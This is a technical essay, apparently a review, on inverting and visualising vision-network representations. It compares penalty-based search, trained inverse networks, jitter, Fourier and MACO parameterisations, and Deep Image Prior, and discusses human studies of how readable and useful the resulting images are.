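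Pixel distance is also a poor guide to resemblance. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of black and white zebra stripes. If the pattern moves by one stripe, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. A plain grey image is half as far from the original as this shifted image is, although it has no stripes.

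Vondrick and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested four ways of inverting HOG. They measured how closely each inversion correlated with the original and asked online workers to sort inversions of 2,000 objects into 20 categories, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Method | Pixel correlation | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best-matching patches in a database | 0.671 | 28% |
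| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 26% |
| Paired dictionaries (HOGgle) | 0.637 | 38% |
| Direct search | 0.620 | 36% |

The two methods with the highest pixel correlation gave blurred images that people recognised least often. Blurring limits the error on a pixel measure because, when an edge could be in any of several places, an average of the possibilities is never very wrong.

The penalised search also loses its advantage over HOGgle when error is measured in pixels. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) measured a normalised pixel error of 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method on HOG and 0.61 for HOGgle. A network they trained to predict photographs from descriptors reached 0.24. They note that this is expected because the training minimised that same error. Training on photographs also let the network estimate colour and overall brightness,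 although HOG contains no information about colour and almost none about overall brightness.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured both kinds of error for AlexNet. Each cell of the next table gives the pixel error, then the feature error, again as percentages of the average distance between two different photographs. A dash marks a value they don't report.

| Method | pool5 | relu6 | relu7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
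| Penalised search | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Network trained on pixel error alone | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| Network trained on pixels, activations and realism | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The penalised search's feature errors agree with the 2015 results for λV = 50, but its pixel errors are so high that an inversion from fc8 is not much closer to the original than an unrelated photograph. At relu6, the network trained on pixels alone has the lowest pixel error, but AlexNet's activations for its blurred images are nearly as far from the target as those for another photograph. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly passed such a network's output through AlexNet and reconstructed it, the images quickly drifted from the original.

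The pixel comparison still has some value despite both results. Dosovitskiy and Brox observed that the penalised inversions from deep layers are sharper than their own but completely lose the colour and position of objects. Their trained networks recovered the colours and rough layout even from fc8, so its activations must contain usable clues to both. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions matched those activations to within 9% but reproduced neither the colours nor the layout.

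The missing clues may lie in the remaining 9%, for example in many weak activations that contribute little to the total distance. Or the activations may only make some colours and positions more likely than others. A network trained on a million photographs can use such tendencies, but the smoothness penalty is the same whether a bird is on the left or the right and whether the sky is green or blue. The trained networks show that AlexNet's last layers keep some information about colour and position, though someone who relied on feature error alone could conclude the opposite from the inversions.

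## Are the penalised images easier to read, and how much of them comes from the penalty?

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how readable their AlexNet inversions were by comparing the inversions' gradients with those of the original photographs, and by asking 13 people which inversions were easier to understand. People preferred some regularisation at every layer tested, and strong regularisation at very deep layers. A readable picture can still mislead, because the penalty shapes every part of it that the target activation does not constrain.

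### Gradient statistics

Mahendran and Vedaldi made a histogram of gradient magnitudes for each of 100 validation photographs, showing the share of pixels in each range of magnitude. They did the same for the inversions at several values of the fidelity weight C. To compare two histograms they used histogram intersection, which takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds them up. The score ranges from 0 for histograms with no overlap to 1 for identical ones.

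The next table uses invented numbers to show how the score behaves.

| Image | Small gradients | Medium gradients | Large gradients | Intersection with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Inversion with too little smoothing | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Inversion with too much smoothing | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.75 |

Both noise and blur lower the score. In the real test, weak regularisation did best for shallow layers and stronger regularisation for intermediate ones. The strength made little difference for the deepest layers, so Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on human judgement there.

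The histograms are presented as a check that regularisation works as expected, and they support little more than that. The smoothness penalty acts directly on gradients, so a suitable weight unsurprisingly brings them closer to those of a photograph. The histogram also contains no information about layout. Cutting a photograph into large tiles and rearranging them would barely change its histogram, but inversions from fully connected layers often look wrong in this way, with parts of an object scattered over the picture.

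At shallow layers, the score partly measures accuracy. A pixel-by-pixel copy of the photograph has the right histogram, so weak regularisation may score best there simply because it preserves more of the original.

### The 2016 human study

For the human study, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers: pool1, relu3, pool5 and fc8. They repeated each inversion with no regularisation (C = ∞), weak regularisation (C = 100) and strong regularisation (C = 1). Participants saw two inversions of the same photograph from the same layer, made with different settings, and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". None of the 13 participants knew this line of research, and some were unfamiliar with computer vision. Each person saw the photographs and layers in a random order, and their first five votes counted as practice.

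Each setting's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. With no preference, every setting would win about half. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that at least a little regularisation is always preferable and that strong regularisation is "highly desirable" for very deep layers.

The study is small. With 25 photographs, four layers and three pairs of settings, there are 300 possible comparisons, so even 100 votes per person would give each comparison only about four votes. The recommended setting for pool1 and relu3, C = 300, was not among the options, so at those layers the study supports using a penalty but not the recommended weight.

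Changing C changes both penalties at once, so the votes don't show how much each contributes. The smoothness penalty probably matters more, since lowering its weight alone made the 2015 inversions of deep layers look unnatural.

A more basic limitation is that the question concerns ease of understanding, not accuracy. If the experimenters had replaced an fc8 inversion with the original photograph, people would presumably have preferred the photograph, but their preference would not be evidence of what fc8 retains. A penalty could likewise lead people to prefer a picture by making it more familiar, without making it reflect more accurately what the layer retains.

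A recent experiment shows that people can feel confident about a feature they have misunderstood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people images that illustrate features of six vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Some participants described a feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and others clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. Average confidence was highest for the DINOv2 network, at 3.68, but clicks were least accurate for that network, and descriptions of its features agreed least with one another.

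### What the penalty fills in

Suppose a layer responds only to the first and last pixels in a row of five, and the target fixes them at 0 and 8. The table shows how different penalties fill in the three pixels between them if the penalties are too weak to change the two fixed values.

| Penalty | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| None, starting from noise | 0, 3, −5, 1, 8 (the noise stays) |
| Alpha-norm | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 |
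| Total variation, β = 1 | 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, or any other row that never falls |
| Smoothness penalty, β = 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

All these rows match the target perfectly. The smooth ramp in the last one is easy to read, but it comes entirely from the penalty. In a real layer, activations depend on weighted sums of many pixels, and the penalty determines whatever those sums do not fix.

Visible structure is better evidence about the network than missing structure. A uniform image has the lowest penalty, so a search that has converged keeps a shape only if it improves the match. The penalty still affects how the shape looks, for example by softening its edges, and an unfinished search can leave blotches from the starting noise. A missing detail is harder to interpret, because either the layer does not respond to it or the penalty has outweighed the response.

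In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that their deepest inversions lack detail, and concluded that the network "captures just a sketch of the objects". The low feature error at these layers supports part of this claim. If an image without feathers produces nearly the same activations as a photograph of a bird, the feathers aren't necessary for those activations. But the layer may still respond to fine detail, since adding a different fine pattern to the smooth image could change its activations considerably, as adversarial perturbations do.

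Heavier smoothing sharply raised the feature error at shallow layers, so the penalty clearly removes texture that the network responds to there. But fine texture can survive the penalty if the network responds to it strongly enough. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised units in VGG-VD-16, the images contained tiny blobs despite the smoothness penalty. They suggest that these blobs strongly activate the network's very small first filters.

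The penalty may also affect the size of patterns. In inversions from layer fc7 of VGG-VD-16, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of an abstract picture were about 70% larger. They attribute the enlargement to an apparent bias in the network towards large, detailed objects.

The quadratic smoothness penalty also favours enlargement. If a smooth pattern fills the image and becomes 70% larger, its gradients shrink by a factor of 1.7 and its penalty by a factor of 1.7², or about 2.9. For flat patches with sharp edges, the penalty falls by a factor of about 1.7, because the same area contains less edge. The penalty alone cannot explain why VGG-VD-16 enlarges patterns more than AlexNet and VGG-M do, since all three use C = 1 at this depth. It could still explain part of the enlargement. Repeating the inversion with a larger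 C would show whether the patterns shrink.

### Flat areas and the field of view

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used flat areas as evidence. They inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of each convolutional layer's map and ignored the rest. The 2016 paper writes this with a mask M, which is one for the selected activations and zero for all others:

ℓ = ‖(Φ(x) − Φ0) ⊙ M‖² / ‖Φ0 ⊙ M‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In AlexNet, the image area that can affect these 25 positions is as wide as one unit's receptive field plus four strides. This width is 27 pixels at conv1, 83 at conv2, 163 at conv3 and 227 (the full image) at conv5.

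The fidelity loss doesn't depend on pixels outside the theoretical field of view, so only the penalties act on them. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that the regulariser encourages parts of the image that don't contribute to the responses "to be switched off". The flatness of this outer region therefore comes from the penalty by design.

They also found that the detailed region was sometimes much smaller than the theoretical field of view, and concluded that the effective field is smaller too. This is plausible, because pixels near the edge of the field reach the selected units through fewer paths than those near the centre. But the size of the detailed region also depends on the penalty weight.

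As given earlier, the penalty removes a share λV·p / (k + λV·p) of a wave. The next table shows this share for three values of λV·p, the pressure towards smoothness, with a response k of 1 at the centre and 0.05 near the edge.

| Pressure towards smoothness | Removed at the centre | Removed near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |

The outer region fades as the penalty becomes heavier, although the network's response to it stays the same. A flat area therefore shows only that the response is weak relative to the penalty. Someone could measure the effective field directly, without a penalty, by altering small parts of the original photograph and recording how much the 25 positions change.

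### Green regions

Many inversions from deep layers contain large green areas. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi claimed that the green comes from the network, not the penalty. In 2016 they repeated the claim more cautiously, calling the green "likely to be intrinsic to the networks". Their main argument is that the penalty only encourages smoothness and treats the colour channels alike.

The argument is sound about hue, because swapping an image's red and green channels leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty cannot favour green over red. If we also swapped the first layer's red and green weights, the swapped image would give the same activations as the original did before. The best image for the altered network would therefore be the old one with red and green exchanged, and its green areas would turn red.

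The colour bias of the 2015 alpha-norm affects red, green and blue equally, so it doesn't weaken the argument. Large green areas also appeared in the 2016 inversions from the fully connected layers of VGG-VD-16, after the revision had removed this bias.

Mahendran and Vedaldi support the argument with three observations:

- The green persisted as they gradually reduced the smoothness penalty.
- It appeared in inversions of ten further photographs without green patches, so it did not have to come from the original.
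- It also appeared with a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs.

None of these tests measures the amount of green, but together they make the penalty an unlikely source of the hue.

The penalties may still explain why the green areas are large and vivid. Smoothing removes fine variation in colour and leaves broad areas. The alpha-norm lets weak gradients produce strong contrast, so a weak gradient towards green across a background could produce a vivid green area.

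It is also unclear in what sense the green is a property of the network. The target activation might specify green, but that is hard to reconcile with the photographs that contained no green, or with the trained networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox, which recovered roughly the right colours from the same kind of activations. Or the activations might leave colour largely undetermined, and the network's derivative tends to lead the search towards green.

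The second explanation seems more likely. Grass and leaves are common in photographs of animals and outdoor scenes, so a network might learn to associate green with many classes. The check with Places would not rule this out, because scene photographs contain plenty of vegetation too.

Turning the green areas of a finished inversion grey and computing the feature error again could help to distinguish the explanations. If the error clearly increased, the match would depend on the green. If it hardly changed, the layer would tolerate either colour, and the green would reflect the path of the search more than the target.

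### Checking a single image

Anyone with the network and the code can run similar checks on other details. The most useful checks are to repeat the inversion with penalty weights that differ by factors of ten and from several random starts, recording the feature error each time. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| What happens to the detail | What happens to the feature error | Likely explanation |
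|---|---|---|
| It disappears with a heavier penalty | Hardly changes | The layer does not need the detail |
| It disappears with a heavier penalty | Rises clearly | The layer responds to the detail, but the penalty removes it |
| It changes with the random start | Similar for all starts | The layer tolerates the variation |
| It changes with the random start | Differs between starts | Some searches ended at poor images |
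| It remains at every weight and from every start | Similar throughout | The detail comes from the target or from a consistent bias of the network |

The first row needs some caution because the feature error covers the whole layer. A small detail may affect only a few units, whose mismatch adds little to the total. Computing the error for the units that respond most to that part of the image makes the check more sensitive.

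Mahendran and Vedaldi restarted the optimisation several times to study which image details VGG-VD-16's activations don't determine. In four inversions of a spoonbill from conv5_2, the legs were in slightly different positions. Inversions of an abstract picture had the same overall texture, but their corners, edges and patch colours differed. The penalty doesn't specify where a leg or a corner should be, so these differences reflect details that the layer doesn't determine, provided that the inversions match their targets equally well.

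Inversions from fc7 varied more, with several copies of the bird or monkey at different positions and sizes. Errors can be less consistent at the low C recommended for such layers, so each picture's feature error should be reported before the pictures are treated as equivalent.

Another check is to keep the penalty fixed and change the target. The first layers of AlexNet contain two groups of channels that work separately. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group by itself and found mostly colour in one and sharper edges and brightness in the other. Because the layer, photograph and type of penalty were the same, the difference between the pictures is good evidence that the groups differ.

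### Can people use the images to predict a unit's behaviour?

A more demanding test of readability is whether an optimised image helps people predict what a network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it as little as possible. These examples were either optimised images or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly.

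Ten people with experience of convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without examples. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others. The optimised images clearly contain useful information, but ordinary photographs that activate the same channel are more useful for this task.

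Borowski and colleagues made their images with lucid 0.3.8, using the settings from *Feature Visualization*. They added a term to make the nine images differ from one another, but they do not list any penalties on pixel values or smoothness. Their results therefore apply to the method as a whole and cannot be attributed to the alpha-norm or total variation. Their task also concerns activation maximisation, whereas the 2016 study was about inversions.

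The optimised images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To remove this difference, Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once an image reached the activation of a typical example photograph. The resulting images had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. Optimised images may need activations far above those of photographs to be readable, which could make them less useful for predicting responses to photographs.

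Colin and colleagues found a problem with this kind of task. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. Instead they scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the two answers.

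The same strategy may have inflated the scores in Borowski and colleagues' study, perhaps more for photographs than for optimised images. In their second experiment, participants who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. With one strongly activating example and no weak ones, they scored 73% and 64%. The advantage of photographs therefore fell from 19 percentage points to 9. The number of strong examples also changed, so the lack of weak examples may not explain the whole drop.

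*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used the same image-making method for a harder task. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different area, and were asked which would activate the unit more strongly. Optimised images should help if they isolate the feature that causes the response, whereas a photograph may also contain objects that merely tend to appear with that feature.

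| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

The figures come from online participants, 50 in each condition. The two lead researchers did only 1 to 6 points better. All types of example helped a little, but optimised images had no clear advantage over the others. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that always choosing the version that left the main object more visible was correct 63% of the time, without any examples. They tested only 18 units, and because the covering square had a fixed size, it could not isolate small features precisely.

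Researchers have since used the same task to test newer images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies it to MACO, a later optimisation method, and *VITAL* also asks people to predict the effects of covering part of an image. In their main 2026 study, Colin and colleagues show each MACO image with nine photographs and maps of where the feature appears, so we can't tell from the scores how much the optimised image contributes.

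An experiment to test the penalties would have to vary their weights and keep the rest of the method fixed. For example, participants could predict a unit's response from images made with C = ∞, 100 and 1. If the images people find easiest to understand also led to the most accurate predictions, this would support the penalties much more strongly than the 2016 votes do.

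## How do the penalties compare with other ways to get natural-looking images?

Any alternative to the penalties also has to keep the optimisation from producing noise that matches the target activations. Jitter and blur alter the image between steps, Fourier methods optimise the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, and some methods generate the image with a second network. A second network trained on photographs usually gives the most realistic pictures, but it makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study.

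### Jitter

Mahendran and Vedaldi took jitter, the random shift before each pass through the network, from Google's "inceptionism" pictures and added it to their objective:

Rα(x) + RTV(x) + C · E[ ℓ(Φ(shift(x; τ₁, τ₂)), Φ0) ]

The horizontal shift τ₁ and the vertical shift τ₂ are random whole numbers from 0 to T − 1, and E is the average over them. The program draws one new pair of shifts at every step instead of computing this average. For inversion, T is the whole number closest to a quarter of the layer's stride. In AlexNet, T is 4 at relu3 and 8 at the fully connected layers. At conv1 it is 1, so the image doesn't move.

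Without jitter, the checkerboard pattern that strided and pooling layers create in the derivative falls on the same pixels at every step, and a grid builds up in the image. Jitter makes the grid fall on different pixels each time, so part of it averages out. If a pattern in the derivative repeats every p pixels, the fraction that survives is

|sin(πT/p)| / (T · sin(π/p))

Jitter with T = 4 completely cancels patterns that repeat every 2 or 4 pixels, including the grid from conv1's stride of 4. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 65% of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 91%, so the coarsest grid is barely affected.

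The smoothness penalty discourages every sharp change, including real edges, whereas jitter discourages only patterns whose effect depends on their exact alignment with the network's grid. An edge that raises the activation at every shift can therefore stay sharp under jitter. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised AlexNet's "tree frog" score, adding jitter to the penalties gave larger and crisper structures, although they show only one pair of images.

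In inversion, jitter also makes the target activation harder to match. The target comes from an unshifted photograph, so even that photograph no longer matches it after a shift of three pixels. This is probably why running the final 50 steps without jitter reduces the feature error.

Random transformations have since become standard, but they haven't been enough for newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. They say the method in *Feature Visualization* used at least a dozen transformations for networks like VGG, and that it didn't work on modern architectures however many were used.

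### Blur and clipping

The Gaussian blur that Yosinski and colleagues used in 2015 is close to a quadratic penalty. If the program blurs the image after every step, the search settles where each step adds back exactly what the blur removes. The resulting image is also the optimum for a certain quadratic penalty. The table compares that penalty, for a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, with the smoothness penalty. Both columns give calculated values for patterns of equal energy, relative to a 32-pixel wave.

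| Pattern | Penalty equivalent to the blur | Smoothness penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 32 pixels long | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 8 pixels long | 19 | 15 |
| Wave 4 pixels long | 125 | 52 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | over 200,000 | 208 |

The penalty and the blur treat broad patterns similarly, but the blur almost entirely excludes the finest ones. Yosinski and colleagues' preferred combination applied the blur only every fourth step, so its effect was milder than the table suggests.

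Clipping rules set a pixel to zero if its value is small or if it has little effect on the unit. This effect is estimated by multiplying the pixel's value by the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel. Clipping removes the faint, irrelevant patterns that the alpha-norm leaves in place. This produces a plain background, but its extent depends on the threshold as well as the network.

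Fel and colleagues object that blurring and total variation suppress real fine features, including edges. One remedy is a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. Another is to smooth the derivative instead of the image. Fine detail then builds up slowly, but it can still appear in the final image if it is consistently present in the derivative.

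### Coarse detail first

*Laplacian Pyramids for Deep Feature Inversion* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2015) smooths the derivative in stages. A Laplacian pyramid splits an image into a very blurred version and several levels of progressively finer detail, which add up to the original. The search starts with only the coarsest of six levels and adds the next one each time it converges, until all six are available.

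While the fine levels are off, the network receives a blurred image, and backpropagation through the blur spreads each pixel's derivative over its neighbours, so neighbouring pixels change together. An extra term penalises detail that leaks into levels that are still off, and vanishes in the last stage. Singh and Namboodiri keep pixels in range without a penalty. They compute each pixel as 2B·s(p) − B, where p is the value the search adjusts and s is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the pixel always stays between −B and B.

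They compared their feature errors with those Mahendran and Vedaldi published in 2015 for their recommended weights, and their own were lower at all 20 AlexNet layers. Part of this advantage arises because Mahendran and Vedaldi did not choose those weights to minimise the error. The next table therefore also gives the lowest error from their three weights. All figures are percentages.

| Layer | Penalised search, recommended weight | Penalised search, best of three weights | Laplacian pyramid |
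|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| relu3 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| conv5 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| fc6 | 18.6 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| fc7 | 17.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| fc8 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

At conv5 most of the difference disappears, and at fc8 the pyramid is slightly worse. Singh and Namboodiri caution that the two papers used different small samples of photographs, and that their own last stage has no regularisation, which improves their figures.

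Even so, the results support the earlier suspicion that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search sometimes ended at poor images. The last stage of the pyramid search has no penalty and starts from a fairly smooth image, and at most layers it got closer to the target than the penalised search did from noise. The starting level also mattered, since inversions from AlexNet's last convolutional layer were visibly worse with two levels than with six.

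With the pyramid, inversions from fully connected layers still showed eyes and lips without their proper arrangement, much as the penalised inversions did. Later methods kept the preference for coarse detail but no longer worked in stages.

### Changing the coordinates of the search

The method in *Feature Visualization* describes the image by the strengths of its waves instead of by its pixels. The search adjusts a set of numbers z, one complex number for each wave, and the image is

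x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up, and w is a fixed factor that is larger for long waves. A small change in z therefore changes a long wave more than a short one.

This differs from a penalty because any image is still possible and has the same fidelity loss as before, and only the path the optimiser takes changes. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, another Distill article, says it may seem surprising that this affects the result, since the objective stays the same. Its first explanation is preconditioning, a standard technique that transforms a problem's inputs to make it easier to optimise.

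Two neighbouring pixels, a and b, illustrate the difference. The new coordinates m and d are defined by a = 4m + d and b = 4m − d, so raising m by 1 raises both pixels by 4, while raising d by 1 raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1. All three searches in the table start from (0, 0). The penalty is the squared difference between the pixels and has the same weight as the squared mismatch.

| Search | Layer computes 3a + b, target 10 | Layer computes a − b, target 10 |
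|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no penalty | (3, 1) | (5, −5) |
| Pixels, smoothness penalty | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| New coordinates, no penalty | (2.54, 2.38) | (5, −5) |

In the first case, many pairs match the target, and the search in new coordinates leads to a nearly even pair. In the second case, the target requires a difference of 10. The search with the penalty stops halfway, but the search in new coordinates still reaches the target.

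Plain gradient descent changes each wave's amplitude in proportion to w². If w is proportional to wavelength, the amplitude of a 32-pixel wave changes 64 times as fast as that of a 4-pixel wave with an equally large derivative, which is close to the ratio of 52 in the smoothness penalty. An optimiser that adapts the step for each coordinate reduces this ratio, to about 8 if it makes the steps in z equal.

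The advantage of long waves fades as the search runs, because more steps can add more fine detail. In activation maximisation, the number of steps therefore partly serves as a penalty weight. *Feature Visualization* presents this approach as promising, and its abstract attributes many poor visualisations to optimisation problems that standard techniques can solve.

The Fourier method worked less well on later networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each wave across the images. The images had much more energy in short waves than photographs do, which they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. They suggest that boosting the long waves no longer works in very deep networks, where the fine patterns eventually appear anyway.

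### Fixing the strength of every wave

Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), removes this possibility. Each complex number in the Fourier transform has a magnitude r, which sets the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its crests:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

MACO fixes each Fourier magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this split because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The constraint halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight. Fel and colleagues also reduced the transformations to two, a random crop and added noise.

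MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave, so every image it can produce has the same squared norm. The smoothness penalty with β = 2 is also the same for all of them, apart from border effects, because it depends only on the energy of each wave. Adding either penalty to MACO would therefore do almost nothing. Total variation proper and the sixth-power alpha-norm would still make a difference, because they also depend on how the waves line up.

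An image with the magnitudes of a photograph but random phases looks like a cloudy texture, so a natural spectrum does not guarantee a natural image. The constraint also prevents flat images, since the image must contain the prescribed amount of fine detail even if the network ignores it. To hide unimportant regions, Fel and colleagues average the derivatives from the whole search and make pixels transparent where the average is small.

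The MACO paper reports better results for its method than for the Fourier method and a pixel-based method, both by eye and on three scores. One score measures how closely an image resembles real photographs of its class. The comparison leaves out methods with learned priors because these would inevitably do well on realism. The same objection applies more weakly to MACO, since its magnitudes also come from ImageNet.

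MACO can be too strict for inversion. Most photographs don't have the average magnitudes it imposes, so the search cannot reproduce them exactly, and MACO has no penalty weight to lower. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a real photograph and exaggerates what a chosen feature responds to in it, concludes that MACO is "over-constrained" for this task. Even with that photograph's magnitudes instead of the average, MACO gave slightly noisier images with lower contrast on InceptionV1.

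MACO is nevertheless still in use. *Sparks of Explainability* applies it to concepts (directions in a layer's activations) for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet. Colin and colleagues also used it in their 2026 study. Other recent methods, such as DeepInversion and VITAL, instead match statistics of activations from real photographs.

### A network trained to invert

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with networks trained to predict a photograph from its representation. They trained one network for each AlexNet layer, using the ImageNet photographs. A trained network inverts a representation in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the penalised search. The method also doesn't need the representation's derivative, so it works on descriptors that gradient descent can't invert.

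Training minimises the squared pixel error. For a given activation, let m be the average of all natural images that could have produced it. The expected error of a prediction f is then

E‖x − f‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − f‖²

Only the second term depends on f, and it is zero when f = m. So the best prediction is the average image, even if it doesn't look like a photograph. The plain grey image in the zebra example does well for the same reason.

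By the same formula, another photograph chosen at random from those with the same activation has twice the expected squared error of m, or about 1.41 times the distance. The middle row of the table is an estimate of this distance, based on the trained network's results, which Dosovitskiy and Brox published along with those of the penalised search. All figures are pixel errors, as percentages of the average distance between two photographs.

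| Image compared with the original | pool5 | relu6 | relu7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the trained network | 35 | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| Random photograph with the same activation (estimate) | 49 | 72 | 79 | 82 |
| Penalised search | 71 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The estimates are upper limits, since the trained network may fall short of the true average. At fc8, the penalised search does almost as well as a genuine photograph with the right class scores might, so its 84% is weak evidence of a bad inversion. At pool5 the gap is much wider, so the penalised search probably gets some properties wrong that the layer determines. Using the average of all photographs every time would score about 71% at every layer, which shows how strongly this measure rewards averages.

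Mahendran and Vedaldi aim to study how inversions differ, which several separate examples show better than one average. Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret whatever stays sharp in the average as following reliably from the activation, and the amount of blur as indicating how much the layer leaves undetermined.

The trained network also helps explain why penalised inversions from fc8 lose colour and layout. Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five largest fc8 activations to zero and found that the reconstruction still depended mostly on the many small activations, which contribute least to the feature error.

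They also checked how much the trained network limited the results by training further networks in which AlexNet's weights could change too, so that its activations would keep the information needed for reconstruction. These gave almost perfect images from conv5 and much lower errors at the deeper layers, so the blur in the original inversions is largely due to information that AlexNet discards. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments include no comparable check on how much detail the penalised search could recover.

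Some of the recovered detail, however, comes from the training photographs. The colours in the HOG inversions must come from them, and these were often right for grass, trees and sky but sometimes wrong. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed their trained networks random values in place of fc6, fc7 or fc8 activations, the networks still produced somewhat realistic pictures.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 method made the images more realistic by adding a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from photographs. The inverting network is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as photographs. With only the discriminator loss and the pixel error, the images were sharp but showed different objects from the original photographs, so a realistic image isn't necessarily a correct inversion. Also requiring the activations to match corrected the objects.

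Related methods search only among the images that a trained generator can produce. Fel and colleagues write that researchers turned to such learned priors when simpler methods failed on networks beyond VGG. The resulting images were readable, but Fel and colleagues think it is impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network being studied.

### An untrained network as the prior

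*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) also uses a second network, but does not train it beforehand. The image is x = f_θ(z), the output of a convolutional network with weights θ for a fixed input z of random noise. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them separately for each image until it has the target activation.

Ulyanov and colleagues' default network has two million weights, more than ten times the number of values in an AlexNet input, so it can produce almost any image. As with the Fourier method, the preference for natural images comes mainly from the path the optimisation takes. They fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network reproduced the first two much faster. Stopping early therefore gives an image with most of the structure and little of the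 noise.

"Deep Image Prior" compared its inversions of AlexNet layers, from conv1 to fc8, with those from the 2016 penalised search and the trained inverse. It describes the improvement over total variation as dramatic, especially at fc6 and fc7, where the penalised images still looked noisy and the new ones were often interpretable. It also found the new images more informative than those from the trained inverse, which tended towards an average. Vedaldi worked on both the penalties and the new method, so the penalties are unlikely to have done worse because they were used incorrectly.

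The comparison is still made by eye, without feature errors. A clearer image might match its target less well, and it's impossible to tell from the printed examples whether it does. The method also takes several minutes per image on a graphics processor.

Ulyanov and colleagues say that their prior, like total variation, is not biased towards a training set. It does favour repetition, because the network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. In their restoration experiments, the network filled large holes with texture from the rest of the picture. The same bias could cause repeated patterns in an inversion. The network's design also matters, since adding one common type of shortcut connection made the filled areas much worse.

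Later assessments concern image restoration, where the true image is known. According to *DeepRED* (2019), the untrained network enlarges images substantially better than total variation but worse than trained networks, and *DeepRED* adds an explicit regulariser back in. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) finds it difficult to pinpoint why the untrained network outperforms such hand-made priors. *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) attributes the advantage to the combination of the architecture and the behaviour of gradient descent, and notes that fully supervised methods usually still score better.

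### How much each method adds by itself

One way to compare the methods is to imagine a layer that doesn't respond to the image. Any structure in the result must then come from the method or its starting point. The table is based on how each method works, not on experiments.

| Method | Image obtained from a layer that never responds |
|---|---|
| Alpha-norm and smoothness penalties | Uniform grey, after enough steps |
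| Jitter or Fourier coordinates alone | The starting image, unchanged |
| MACO | A cloudy texture, if the phases start at random |
| Untrained network | The texture that its random starting weights produce |
| Network trained to invert | The average training photograph |
| Generator trained on photographs | A realistic picture |

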